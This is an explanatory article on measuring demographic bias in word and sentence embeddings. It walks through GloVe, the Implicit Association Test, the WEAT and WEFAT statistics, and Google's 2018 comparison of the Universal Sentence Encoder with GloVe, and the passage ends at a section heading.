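# Demographic bias in sentence embeddings: association tests for sex, age and regional names

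## Embeddings, sentence encoders and the psychological test behind the measurements

Demographic bias in sentence embeddings is a systematic difference in how a language model represents text about women and men, young and old people, or people whose first names suggest different origins. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a piece of text. Texts that people use in similar ways get similar vectors, so a program can compare their meanings by comparing the vectors. Since about 2016, researchers have used such comparisons to test embeddings for bias, for instance to check whether African American first names lie further from pleasant words than European American first names do. They took the design of these tests, and most of the word lists, from a reaction-time experiment in social psychology.

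The scores take little computation, but it is hard to tell what they imply for someone whose name passes through a search engine or a hiring tool. Psychologists have argued over much the same problem in tests of human subjects.

### How GloVe turns counts into vectors

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) described what became one of the standard ways of learning these vectors. The first step is to count, for every word in a large body of text, which other words occur within ten words of it on either side. An immediate neighbour adds 1 to the count, a neighbour two words away adds 1/2, and so on. The results go into a table whose entry X_ij is the weighted number of times word j occurs near word i.

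Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, so Pennington and his co-authors looked at ratios. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. The ratio was close to 1 for "water" (1.36), which is related to both, and for "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither. A ratio far from 1 therefore marks a word that distinguishes ice from steam.

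GloVe then fits vectors to the table. Every word gets a vector w for its role as the central word, a second vector w̃ for its role as a neighbour, and a correction term b or b̃ for each role. All of these start out random, and the program adjusts them until, for each pair of words that occur together,

w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j ≈ log X_ij

The first term is a dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation, weighting each pair by (X_ij / 100)^(3/4), or by 1 once its count reaches 100. Rare pairs, whose counts are noisy, therefore have less influence, and the cap keeps very frequent pairs from dominating. Pairs that never occur together, which make up 75 to 95 per cent of the table, get zero weight. A word's final vector is the sum of its w and w̃, and often has 300 entries.

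Nobody labels words as pleasant or female during training. But a name that often appears near the same words as "prison" will get a vector that points in a similar direction to the vector for "prison", and this is enough to associate the name with an unpleasant word. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan built the first of the association tests on a ready-made GloVe embedding, trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. They chose it over training their own partly because real applications might use the same vectors.

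### From words to whole texts

A sentence encoder produces one vector for a whole text, or for a single word, which it treats as a very short text. The crudest method is to average the word vectors. This ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector.

Other encoders use attention. An attention layer replaces each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words in the text. It computes the weights from the vectors themselves, which usually also include information about position. After several such layers, "grace" has different vectors in "Grace phoned the doctor" and "she moved with grace", whereas a case-blind word embedding gives both the same vector. A pooling step then reduces the word vectors to a single vector by averaging them, taking the largest value in each dimension, or keeping only the vector at one designated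 place in the text. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder of 2018 came in two versions, one that averages word vectors and one that uses attention.

Pooling mixes a name's vector with those of the other words in the sentence, which is one reason researchers test sentence encoders on single words or short, bland sentences.

Developers who pay to use an encoder don't see these internal workings. OpenAI's programming guide *Vector embeddings* describes submitting a text and receiving a list of 1,536 or 3,072 numbers, depending on the model.

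### Cosine similarity, and what the vectors are for

The usual measure of how related two texts are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value runs from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose "rose" has the vector (3, 4), "wasp" (0, 5), "peace" (4, 3) and "filth" (-3, 4). All four have length 5. The cosine between "rose" and "peace" is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and between "rose" and "filth" it is (-9 + 16) / 25 = 0.28, so "rose" leans towards "peace" by 0.68. For "wasp" the two cosines are 0.60 and 0.80, so it leans towards "filth" by 0.20. "Wasp" is still fairly close to "peace", and it appears unpleasant only because it is closer to "filth". Lengthening "wasp" to (0, 50) would change nothing, because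 cosine does not depend on length.

Search engines embed the query and every document, then return the documents whose embeddings have the highest cosines with the query's. Matching résumés to a job advertisement works the same way, with the advertisement as the query, and a recommender finds the items whose embeddings are closest to that of something the user already liked. Embeddings can also be the input to an ordinary statistical model. In OpenAI's worked example, a model given only the embeddings of Amazon food reviews predicts the reviewers' star ratings with an average error of 0.39 stars.

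One use in the same guide closely resembles an association test, with the same subtraction as in the "rose" and "wasp" example. To classify a review without training data, the sample code embeds the words "positive" and "negative", subtracts the review's cosine with "negative" from its cosine with "positive", and labels the review positive if the result is above zero. If a person's name in a review moved the vector slightly towards "negative", it could in principle change the label, though the rest of the text would normally matter far more.

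### The Implicit Association Test

The subtraction is modeled on a laboratory task, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers associations from how quickly people sort words. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the test. In the version about race, a person first sorts names, pressing a left key for Black names and a right key for White ones, and then sorts other words, pressing left for pleasant and right for unpleasant. The two tasks then alternate on the same keys, so that Black names share a key with pleasant words. After practicing with the name keys swapped, the person repeats the combined task with White names and pleasant words on the same key. The score is the difference in response time between the two combined tasks, because people sort faster when they already associate the categories that share a key.

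The Implicit Association Test (IAT) was first tried on a harmless subject, with 32 students sorting flowers and insects. They were on average 167 milliseconds faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did. In the race experiment, 26 White students were 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared the key with pleasant words than when Black names did. The same students showed practically no preference on a questionnaire that had them rate both groups on scales such as good to bad. Nineteen of the 26 reported no preference or favoured Black people, but 18 of those 19 had IAT scores in favour of White names.

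Psychologists report such results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the measurements. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The race test gave a d of 1.30 with male names and 1.03 with female names, compared with 1.35 for flowers and insects. The race effect was therefore smaller in d, although it was larger in milliseconds. The d values are calculated from the logarithms of the response times, which reflect proportional differences, and on that scale the average gap was smaller in the race test. Psychologists also report a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference, since even a trivial difference will produce a small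 p-value if there are enough measurements.

Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that familiarity could explain their race result, since their White students knew the White names better than the Black ones and people tend to like what is familiar. In reply, they pointed to their first experiment, where insect and weapon words came out as less pleasant than flower and musical-instrument words despite being more common in English. This rules out familiarity as the only explanation, but doesn't show how much of the race result it explains. A similar problem arises in embeddings, where a rare name's vector is learned from fewer occurrences.

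Researchers have long disputed whether the IAT predicts behaviour. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, compared rival estimates of the average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour, .236 and .148, and argued that effects of this size can still matter across a whole society. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the scores predict discrimination poorly on any of these analyses. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, pooled 217 research reports and found correlations from .02 to .37, depending on the study's method. A critical post on the Replication Index blog, *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), puts the effect in a recent joint study by researchers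 with opposing views at about .16.

Caliskan and colleagues adapted the design to embeddings by replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. Names or flowers serve as target words, and pleasant and unpleasant words serve as attribute words. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two target lists' average associations, divided by the standard deviation of the associations over all the target words. A tiny difference in cosine similarity can therefore give a large d. If the standard deviation is 0.02, for example, a difference of 0.03 gives a d of 1.5. The conventional labels of small, medium and large come from experiments on people, and Caliskan and colleagues warn that their own figures don't have the same meaning, because their "subjects" are words.

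### Where the names come from

For regional names, meaning first names that signal regional or ethnic origin, the IAT used 25 male and 25 female names per group. Psychology students had judged these names more likely to belong to White or to Black Americans. The lists for male and female names and for young and old people's names are shorter, with eight names per group, and come from IATs that psychologists put online. Ratliff and Smith (2024), in *The Implicit Association Test*, count more than forty million completed tests on the Project Implicit website. The gender lists are binary, and the literature uses "sex" and "gender" loosely for what they measure.

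Another set of regional names comes from a field experiment on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, half under distinctively White names and half under distinctively African American names. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the résumés with White names and 6.45 per cent of those with African American names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of work experience. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent under White names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent under African American names.

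Caliskan and her co-authors describe these résumés as identical, which is slightly imprecise. A typical employer received four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and the researchers randomly chose one of each pair to carry an African American name. The same résumé therefore went out under both kinds of name, and over thousands of applications the name was the only systematic difference.

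Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names with more care than the psychologists had. They took Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, picked the names whose frequencies differed most by race, and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. Maurice and Jerome are distinctively African American by frequency, but they failed this second check because many people do not hear them that way. Jerome is still on the IAT's list of Black male names. Because a first name may also hint at social class, Bertrand and Mullainathan also looked at the mothers' education on the birth certificates and found little relationship between it and a name's callback rate.

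### Associations and outcomes

Some measures of bias in embeddings test associations, as the IAT does, and others test behaviour, as the résumé experiment did with employers. An intrinsic measure uses only the vectors, for example by comparing the cosines between names and pleasant words. An extrinsic measure uses the behaviour of a system built on the vectors, such as its error rates by group or the rank it gives to equally qualified applicants with different names. Intrinsic measures take seconds and need no application, while extrinsic measures require choosing a task, collecting data and deciding what equal treatment would look like. The result of one kind of measure doesn't determine the result of the other, because a classifier trained on top of an embedding may rely heavily on the directions in which names differ, or hardly at all.

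The harm can also differ in kind. Stereotyping is a harm of representation, in which a system portrays a group in a narrow or demeaning way, even if no one loses a job as a result. Caliskan, in *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics*, gives the example of two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun, which ChatGPT translated as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Unequal allocation is a harm of distribution, in which members of one group are less likely to get something of value, such as a loan or an interview. An association test gives fairly direct evidence of stereotyping. To measure unequal allocation, researchers have to observe the decisions themselves, as they did in Boston and Chicago by setting up voice mailboxes and counting the calls.

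## How the word embedding association test works, and what it found in GloVe

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) applies the subtraction from the "rose" and "wasp" example to lists of words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) first described it in a long draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, which had eight tests. In April 2017 Caliskan and colleagues published a shorter article in *Science* with ten tests, which became the standard set.

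The test uses two lists of target words (X and Y) and two lists of attribute words (A and B). It uses lists rather than single words because most words have several meanings, which makes the cosine similarity between any two words noisy.

### From cosines to an effect size

The first step is to measure how far one target word, w, leans towards A rather than B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

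If a name has cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 with two pleasant words, and 0.18 and 0.12 with two unpleasant words, the averages are 0.25 and 0.15. The difference is s = 0.10, so the name is slightly closer on average to the pleasant words.

Suppose this name is in list X with two others, whose s-values are 0.06 and 0.02, and that the three names in list Y have 0.04, -0.02 and -0.08. The test statistic is the difference between the two sums:

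S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s over X − sum of s over Y

Here it is 0.18 − (−0.06) = 0.24. The effect size uses the means instead:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y

The means are 0.06 and -0.02, which differ by 0.08. The six values average 0.02, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.020. Dividing this by six and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.058, and a d of 1.39. Many statistics programs divide by five instead, which gives the sample standard deviation, 0.063, and a d of 1.26. The published formula doesn't specify which to use. The two versions differ by about 3 per cent with 16 target words and by less than 1 per cent with 64, so the choice matters mainly for very small examples like this one.

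Dividing every s by 100 would shrink the gap between the means to 0.0008 and the standard deviation to 0.00058, but d would still be 1.39. So d measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how large the gap is in cosine terms. Adding 0.10 to every s would also leave d at 1.39, even though all six names would then lie closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. A large d for regional names can therefore occur even if African American names lean towards pleasant words, as long as they do so less strongly than European American names. Bryson (2017), in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True*, gives a similar warning that it is not entirely correct to summarise the IAT's result as people finding flowers more pleasant than insects, because the test always pairs all four categories at once.

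When the standard deviation is computed with the population formula, d cannot exceed 2, as Caliskan-Islam and her co-authors mention in a footnote. The standard deviation covers both lists together, so it includes the gap between their means. If that gap is 2g, each list's mean is g from the overall mean, because the lists are equally long. The variance over all the words is the average variance within the lists plus g². The standard deviation is therefore at least g, and d, which is 2g divided by the standard deviation, is at most 2. It equals 2 only if all the words in X share one value of s and all the words in Y share another.

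Psychologists who compare two groups of people usually divide the difference between the group means by the spread within the groups, and that version of d has no upper limit. On that scale, the example's 1.39 would be 1.92, and a WEAT score of 1.8 would be above 4. This is one more reason not to apply the conventional labels of small, medium and large to WEAT scores.

### The permutation test

A d of 1.39 from six names could easily be luck. To find out how easily, researchers redivide the target words into two new lists of equal size, leave the attribute words alone, and compute the statistic again. If the original grouping meant nothing, many other groupings should do as well. The p-value is the share of all equal splits that beat the real one:

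p = Pr[ S(X_i, Y_i, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B) ]

Six names can be split into two lists of three in 20 ways. The six s-values sum to 0.12, so a split whose first list sums to T has the statistic 2T − 0.12. The real split has T = 0.18. Only one split has a higher T. Its first list has the s-values 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, which sum to 0.20 and give a statistic of 0.28. The p-value is therefore 1/20 = 0.05.

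In the text, however, Caliskan and colleagues define p as the probability of the "observed (or greater)" difference, which includes ties. The real split ties with itself, so two of the 20 splits count and p doubles to 0.10. The wording is safer than the formula, because the formula's strict inequality would give p = 0 for any two perfectly separated lists, however short. The same passage describes swapping the attribute words, whereas the formula reshuffles the target words. The manual for a later software package, R-universe's *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024), follows the formula on both points. The test is also one-sided, so a strong association in the unexpected direction gives a p near 1.

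Ties hardly matter for longer lists. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 splits, and two lists of 32 allow about 1.8 × 10^18, which is too many to go through, so programs draw a random sample. R-universe's *Replication*, a rerun of the ten tests on the same GloVe vectors, uses 1,000 random splits. It runs the test on diseases twice. The value of d is 1.38 both times because it doesn't depend on the splits, but p, which is estimated from them, is 0.004 the first time and 0.001 the second.

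Because the "subjects" are words, a small p means that randomly regrouping these words would rarely produce a gap as large. The p-value does not measure how widely people share the association. Caliskan and colleagues compare this to knowing the average association of everyone who wrote the corpus without knowing how the writers differ from one another.

### The ten tests

Caliskan and colleagues chose IATs that covered general social attitudes and used words rather than pictures. Because they reused the psychologists' word lists, they had little room to pick words that would give the result they wanted. Each row of the table pairs the first target list with the first attribute list, as the human studies would predict.

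| Test | Target words | Attribute words | Words per target list | Words per attribute list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | European American, African American names (from the IAT) | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 25 |
| 4 | European American, African American names (from the résumé experiment) | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | 25 |
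| 5 | The names of test 4 | Pleasant, unpleasant (newer, shorter lists) | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | Young people's, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 8 |

Tests 7 and 8 reverse the roles of test 6, with school subjects as the targets and words such as "he", "brother", "she" and "daughter" as the attributes. In the age test, the young names include Tiffany, Kristy and Joey, and the old names include Ethel, Gertrude and Mortimer.

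For test 3, Caliskan and colleagues dropped 18 of the 50 African American names from the IAT because they were too rare in the web text to have a GloVe vector. They then removed 18 European American names at random to keep the lists equal. The résumé names went from 18 to 16 per group for the same reason. The results therefore cover only the more common African American names.

### What GloVe contained

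All ten associations appeared in GloVe in the predicted direction. Flowers and insects gave a d of 1.50, and instruments and weapons 1.53. These two associations are harmless and serve mainly to show that the method detects associations people would recognise. For regional names, d was 1.41 with the names from the IAT, and 1.50 and 1.28 with the résumé names, depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. The highest d, 1.81, was for male names with career words and female names with family words. Mathematics and arts gave the lowest, 1.06, and science and arts gave 1.24. Diseases gave 1.38, and young and old people's names 1.21. The p-values ranged from about 10^-8 for the IAT's regional names to 0.018 for mathematics and arts.

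The R-universe rerun reproduces every d and also prints the raw sums needed to calculate the gaps in cosine. Flowers and insects differ by an average of 0.090 per word, and the résumé names of test 4 by 0.045. Both tests have a d of 1.50 because the s-values of the names also vary only half as much. The gap is 0.158 for career and family but 0.025 for mathematics and arts, a sixfold difference between two gender tests that the effect sizes alone do not show.

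Comparing GloVe's scores with human ones is mostly a mistake, because the human d divides by a spread of reaction times and GloVe's d divides by a spread among words. In the online IAT on career and family, nearly 39,000 people produced a d of 0.72, compared with 1.81 in GloVe. On age, people scored 1.42 and GloVe 1.21. These differences don't show that GloVe is more sexist than the public or less ageist.

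Caliskan and colleagues repeated all ten tests with word2vec, which learns its vectors by predicting words from their neighbours. They used a version that Google had trained on about 100 billion words of news. Nine of the tests were again significant, but the age test was not (d = -0.08, p = 0.57). The effect size for the IAT's regional names fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and for the résumé names with the short attribute lists it fell from 1.28 to 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the age test's failure to its short lists and rare names, which is plausible because the news corpus was much smaller than the web crawl. But the gender effects barely changed (1.89, 0.97 and 1.24), although those tests use equally short lists. At least for these two embeddings, the results for age and regional names depend more on the choice of embedding than the gender results do.

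Even a robust score for regional names can have more than one explanation. The 25 unpleasant words in tests 3 and 4 include "jail" and "poverty". A name may lie near them because writers dislike people with that name, or because writers report on unequal rates of imprisonment and poverty, and the cosine is the same either way. Bryson suggests a third explanation, that the names of whichever group dominates a culture pick up pleasant associations. In the original IAT experiments, Korean Americans and Japanese Americans each found their own group's names more pleasant. Bryson and her co-authors could not test this explanation with WEAT because they could not tell which parts of the web each group had written.

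Caliskan and colleagues also present tests 4 and 5 as evidence that implicit bias helps explain the callback gap in the Boston and Chicago experiment. The draft is more explicit that this treats a name's closeness to pleasant words as a proxy for an invitation to interview. Neither version checks whether the individual names with the lowest s also received the fewest callbacks. The two groups of names differ in both the embeddings and the experiment, which is consistent with the hypothesis but also with several others.

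### Checking the vectors against real statistics

For some associations there is a fact to compare with. Caliskan and colleagues built a companion test for these, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It has a single list of target words, and gives each word its own score:

(mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

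The numerator is s, and the denominator is the standard deviation of this one word's cosines over the attribute words, not of s over many target words. For the name in the worked example, the denominator is 0.065 with the population formula, so the score is 0.10 / 0.065 = 1.54. The researcher then fits a straight line to see how well the scores track a real-world number.

The first application used 50 occupations as target words and female and male terms as attributes. It compared each occupation's association with female rather than male terms to the percentage of women among American workers in that occupation in 2015. GloVe has vectors only for single words, so Caliskan and colleagues reduced official job titles to broader ones ("chemical engineer" became "engineer") and dropped titles they couldn't reduce. The correlation between the two measures was 0.90.

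The second application used 50 first names given to both women and men, such as Kelly, Jamie and Jesse. Caliskan and colleagues grouped names into ten-point bands by the percentage of women among their bearers in the 1990 census, and took the most popular names in each band. Some names, such as Will, are also ordinary words, and GloVe gives both uses one vector, so they discarded the 20% of names whose vectors were least typical of names. The correlation between a name's association with female words and the percentage of its bearers who are women was 0.84. According to the R-universe manual, it is unclear how the published gender scores were derived from the census data, so the rerun used Social Security records instead, and the correlation was 0.86. In the rerun, Courtney (1.11) and Kelly (0.99) lean female, Jamie (0.08) is close to neutral, and Jesse (-0.62) leans male.

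Correlations this high show that the scores order and space the occupations much as the labour statistics do. They don't show that a score of zero corresponds to equal numbers of women and men, because a constant tilt towards one gender would leave the correlation unchanged. Such a tilt seems to exist, since Caliskan later reported that 77 per cent of the 1,000 most frequent words in common English word embeddings lie closer to male than to female terms. She also renamed the single-word score the Single-Category WEAT and gave it its own permutation test, which shuffles the attribute words. By that measure, "scientist" leans towards men in GloVe with a d of 0.80, though some of this may reflect the general tilt rather than anything specific to science.

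If embeddings reflect who does which job, they might also reflect how unequal a place is. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) tested this on English-language tweets from 2018 in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*. They trained a separate embedding for each of 99 countries and 51 American regions (the states and Washington, D.C.), and compared the biases in these embeddings with 18 international and five American statistics on gender gaps. They measured a word's bias by its position along a gender axis, rather than with WEAT. The axis was the direction of the difference between the average vectors of female and male words. They then averaged the biases of words on the same theme, such as government or threats.

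The strongest correlation was with pay. In 2016 women earned between 69.9 cents (Utah) and 91.2 cents (Vermont) for every dollar men earned, and the figure was lower in states where words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned more towards female. This accounted for 51 per cent of the variation between states (R² = 0.51). Across countries, women had more political power where words about government leaned female (R² = 0.28). Friedman and colleagues also tested lists of random words as a control, and the R² for these never exceeded 0.09.

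Some of this strength probably comes from the search. The American analysis crossed nine themed lists with five statistics, and 0.51 is the highest of the 45 results. The program also used a fifth of the places to pick the most useful words in each list, then measured the fit on all the places, including that fifth. When Friedman and colleagues picked the words using all the places at once, the fit between threat words and pay on the same tweets was 0.61 with word2vec but only 0.30 with GloVe. In the international data, none of the lists was closely related to a survey measure of equal wages. The random lists make it hard to dismiss the whole pattern as noise, but the individual figures are less reliable than the correlation for occupations, where the researchers had one word list and one obvious statistic.

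Social scientists now also use association tests to study societies. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) cite work on 200 years of stereotypes about social groups, and on clinical notes, legal opinions and dozens of languages. But they also argue that the scores can be distorted when vectors crowd into a few directions.

### Accurate associations that are harmful to act on

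Bryson says that some of the associations reflect aspects of historical reality and others are simply false. Some readers drew the wrong lesson, and she calls one response, "You realise you just proved prejudices are true", the most terrible she had to the work. People who take the IAT link "good" with the right hand and "bad" with the left far more easily than the reverse, but nobody takes this as evidence about left hands. The correlation of 0.90 supports the accuracy of the associations between gender and occupations, where official statistics exist. It doesn't support the association between African American names and unpleasant words, because there are no comparable statistics on pleasantness.

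An accurate association can still do harm. Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" in the neutral sense common in machine learning, to mean any prior information. They call a bias stereotyped if it comes from parts of human culture that lead to harmful behaviour, and use "prejudiced" only for actions based on such a bias. In the draft, they illustrate the difference with the occupation vectors. These vectors would be bad for judging job applicants, since an individual woman's ability as a mechanic doesn't depend on how many other mechanics are women. But a historian would need this information to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

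Machine translation can exaggerate a gender imbalance in the statistics it learned from. If 70 per cent of the people in an occupation are men, a program that always picks the more likely pronoun writes "he" every time. In 2016, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the 50 occupations through Google Translate, from a language with a gender-neutral pronoun into English. Most came out with "he" and about a quarter with "she", and the gender association of the word vectors predicted the pronoun almost perfectly.

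In the draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". They are sceptical of debiasing, which means altering the vectors so that, for example, occupations no longer differ by gender. They call this "fairness through blindness" and expect it to reduce accuracy and to leave other words from which a system can recover the same prejudice. The *Science* article is milder and describes the best-known debiasing method as complementary work.

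Both versions recommend leaving the associations in the vectors and adding explicit rules about how a system may act on them. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan speaks of treating biases as part of the language and deciding openly which are acceptable. Bryson's example is the text prediction on a phone, which learns likely words from what people write but never completes certain offensive ones because its makers have ruled them out. Blocking a word is easy, but a rule for a hiring tool would have to cover a slight shift in the ranking of thousands of résumés, where no single output looks wrong. The draft acknowledges that its proposal has no straightforward algorithmic form.

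## The 2018 comparison of the Universal Sentence Encoder with GloVe

Less than a year after the *Science* article, Google ran the ten tests on a sentence encoder it was giving away to developers. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) came out in March with scores for one version of the encoder, USE-DAN. At a conference that autumn, the same researchers presented *Universal Sentence Encoder for English* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which added scores for the other version, USE-Transformer. The researchers call the results "encouraging" in both abstracts.

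### The two encoders

DAN stands for deep averaging network. USE-DAN averages the vectors for every word and every pair of neighbouring words in the text. The word pairs keep a little of the word order that plain averaging loses. USE-DAN then passes the average through a feedforward network, a stack of layers that transforms one vector into another without attention.

USE-Transformer applies attention first and then averages the resulting word vectors. Its computing time and memory grow with the square of the sentence's length, while USE-DAN's time grows only in proportion to it. But a classifier built on USE-Transformer classified 82.2 per cent of film reviews correctly, against 72.2 per cent for one built on USE-DAN. Developers with long texts or limited hardware still had good reason to choose USE-DAN, so the bias scores of both versions matter.

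Google trained both versions on text from Wikipedia, news sites, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums, using three tasks at once. The first, modelled on an earlier encoder called Skip-Thought, is to predict the sentences around a given sentence. The second is to predict the reply to a message in a conversation. The third uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, in which people marked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. GloVe was trained only on counts of neighbouring words.

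The association tests use bare words, so each name is a one-word text. There are no other words for USE-DAN to average with the name or for attention to combine with it. The scores therefore depend on what each version learned about isolated words, and give little evidence of how it treats a name within a sentence.

Two details of the preprocessing particularly affect names. First, the encoder converts its input to lower case, so it can't distinguish the name Bill from a bill, or Frank from the adjective. The GloVe embedding has separate vectors for the capitalised forms. Second, the encoder gives each word outside its vocabulary one of 400,000 reserve vectors, chosen by a formula from the spelling alone, so two unrelated rare names can get the same vector. GloVe has no vector for such words.

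### The published scores

The table gives the scores from the conference paper, in the order and numbering of the *Science* article.

| Test | Targets and attributes | GloVe d | GloVe p | USE-DAN d | USE-DAN p | USE-Transformer d | USE-Transformer p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 10^-7 | 1.38 | 10^-6 | 1.47 | 10^-7 |
| 2 | Instruments, weapons; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 | 10^-7 | 1.44 | 10^-7 | 1.65 | 10^-7 |
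| 3 | European American, African American names (IAT); pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 | 10^-8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 4 | European American, African American names (résumés); pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 10^-4 | -0.37 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 5 | The names of test 4; pleasant, unpleasant (short lists) | 1.28 | 10^-3 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 10^-2 |
| 6 | Male, female names; career, family | 1.81 | 10^-3 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
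| 7 | Mathematics, arts; male, female terms | 1.06 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 8 | Science, arts; male, female terms | 1.24 | 10^-2 | 0.24 | 0.32 | -0.21 | 0.67 |
| 9 | Mental, physical disease; temporary, permanent | 1.38 | 10^-2 | 1.60 | 10^-2 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 10 | Young, old people's names; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 | 10^-2 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The conference paper gives p-values as coarse powers of ten, such as 10^-2 for USE-DAN on diseases, where the March paper has p = 0.0027. USE-DAN's effect sizes match in the two papers after rounding, although the conference paper names a newer release of the model. The papers therefore can't count as independent confirmation of each other.

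Cer and colleagues conclude that their encoders, like GloVe, reproduce the human association between flowers and pleasantness, but show weaker associations than GloVe on the probes for ageism, racism and sexism. In a footnote, they say they did not set out to reduce bias, and they urge developers to check whether bias affects their own applications. Nothing in the design would therefore keep these associations weak in a later release.

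The 2018 comparison is right about the direction of the difference. Both versions of the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) score below GloVe in all seven tests of regional names, gender and age. The seven scores average 1.36 for GloVe, 0.37 for USE-DAN and 0.33 for USE-Transformer. Although the two USE versions have similar averages, their scores across the seven tests are practically uncorrelated (r = -0.05).

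### Age and gender

The March paper's claim that the encoder has weaker associations for ageism than GloVe rests on one test, which uses lists of eight young and eight old people's names. USE-DAN, the only version the paper tested, scores 1.01, which is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 and not far below GloVe's 1.21. The claim therefore depended on a difference of 0.20 between the two scores. USE-Transformer, which the paper did not test, scores 0.06.

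The order is reversed in the test of male and female names with career and family words. USE-DAN scores 0.02, the largest drop from GloVe in any of the gender tests. USE-Transformer scores 0.95, which is about half of GloVe's 1.81 and is significant (p = 0.03). Based on this test, a developer worried about gender stereotypes would choose USE-DAN, but one worried about age would choose USE-Transformer.

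The results for school subjects are inconclusive. USE-DAN leans in the stereotyped direction for mathematics (0.59) and less so for science (0.24), but neither score is significant. USE-Transformer scores 0.12 for mathematics and -0.21 for science. USE-DAN's mathematics score would be due to chance if it had no gender associations, but its careers score would be very hard to explain if it had the same associations as GloVe. The three tests probably don't measure a single gender bias in the encoder, since they use different words and only test 6 relies on first names.

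### Regional names

USE-DAN's three scores for regional names are 0.36, -0.37 and 0.72. The last two come from tests that use the same résumé names, as the word lists in the draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues confirm. These two tests differ only in their pleasant and unpleasant words.

Six of the eight pleasant words in test 5, such as "love" and "friend", are also on the older, longer list in test 4. That list also includes less obvious choices, such as "diploma" and "vacation". The unpleasant lists have only one word in common. The older list consists largely of crimes, illnesses and misfortunes, such as "murder", "cancer" and "divorce". Half the words on the newer list ("terrible", "horrible", "nasty" and "awful") express general disapproval.

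Changing the words hardly matters in GloVe, where d falls from 1.50 to 1.28. In USE-DAN, d rises from -0.37, which is in the unexpected direction, to a significant 0.72. It also rises in USE-Transformer, from 0.21 to 0.93. The score of -0.37 isn't good evidence that USE-DAN associates African American names more strongly with pleasant words, since a one-sided test in that direction would give a p of about 0.13. Still, a study using only test 4 would have found no sign of the usual association in either version of USE, though it appears in both on test 5.

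Both versions of the encoder have their highest scores for regional names with the newer list, which includes neither "jail" nor "poverty". This is some evidence against the suggestion that GloVe's scores reflect reporting on imprisonment and poverty. Reporting could still contribute through "war", which is on the newer list and makes up an eighth of its average, because Hakim, Kareem and Rasheed are also common names in countries whose wars are often in the news. Checking this would require the cosines for individual words, which Cer and colleagues did not publish.

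### Diseases, flowers and instruments

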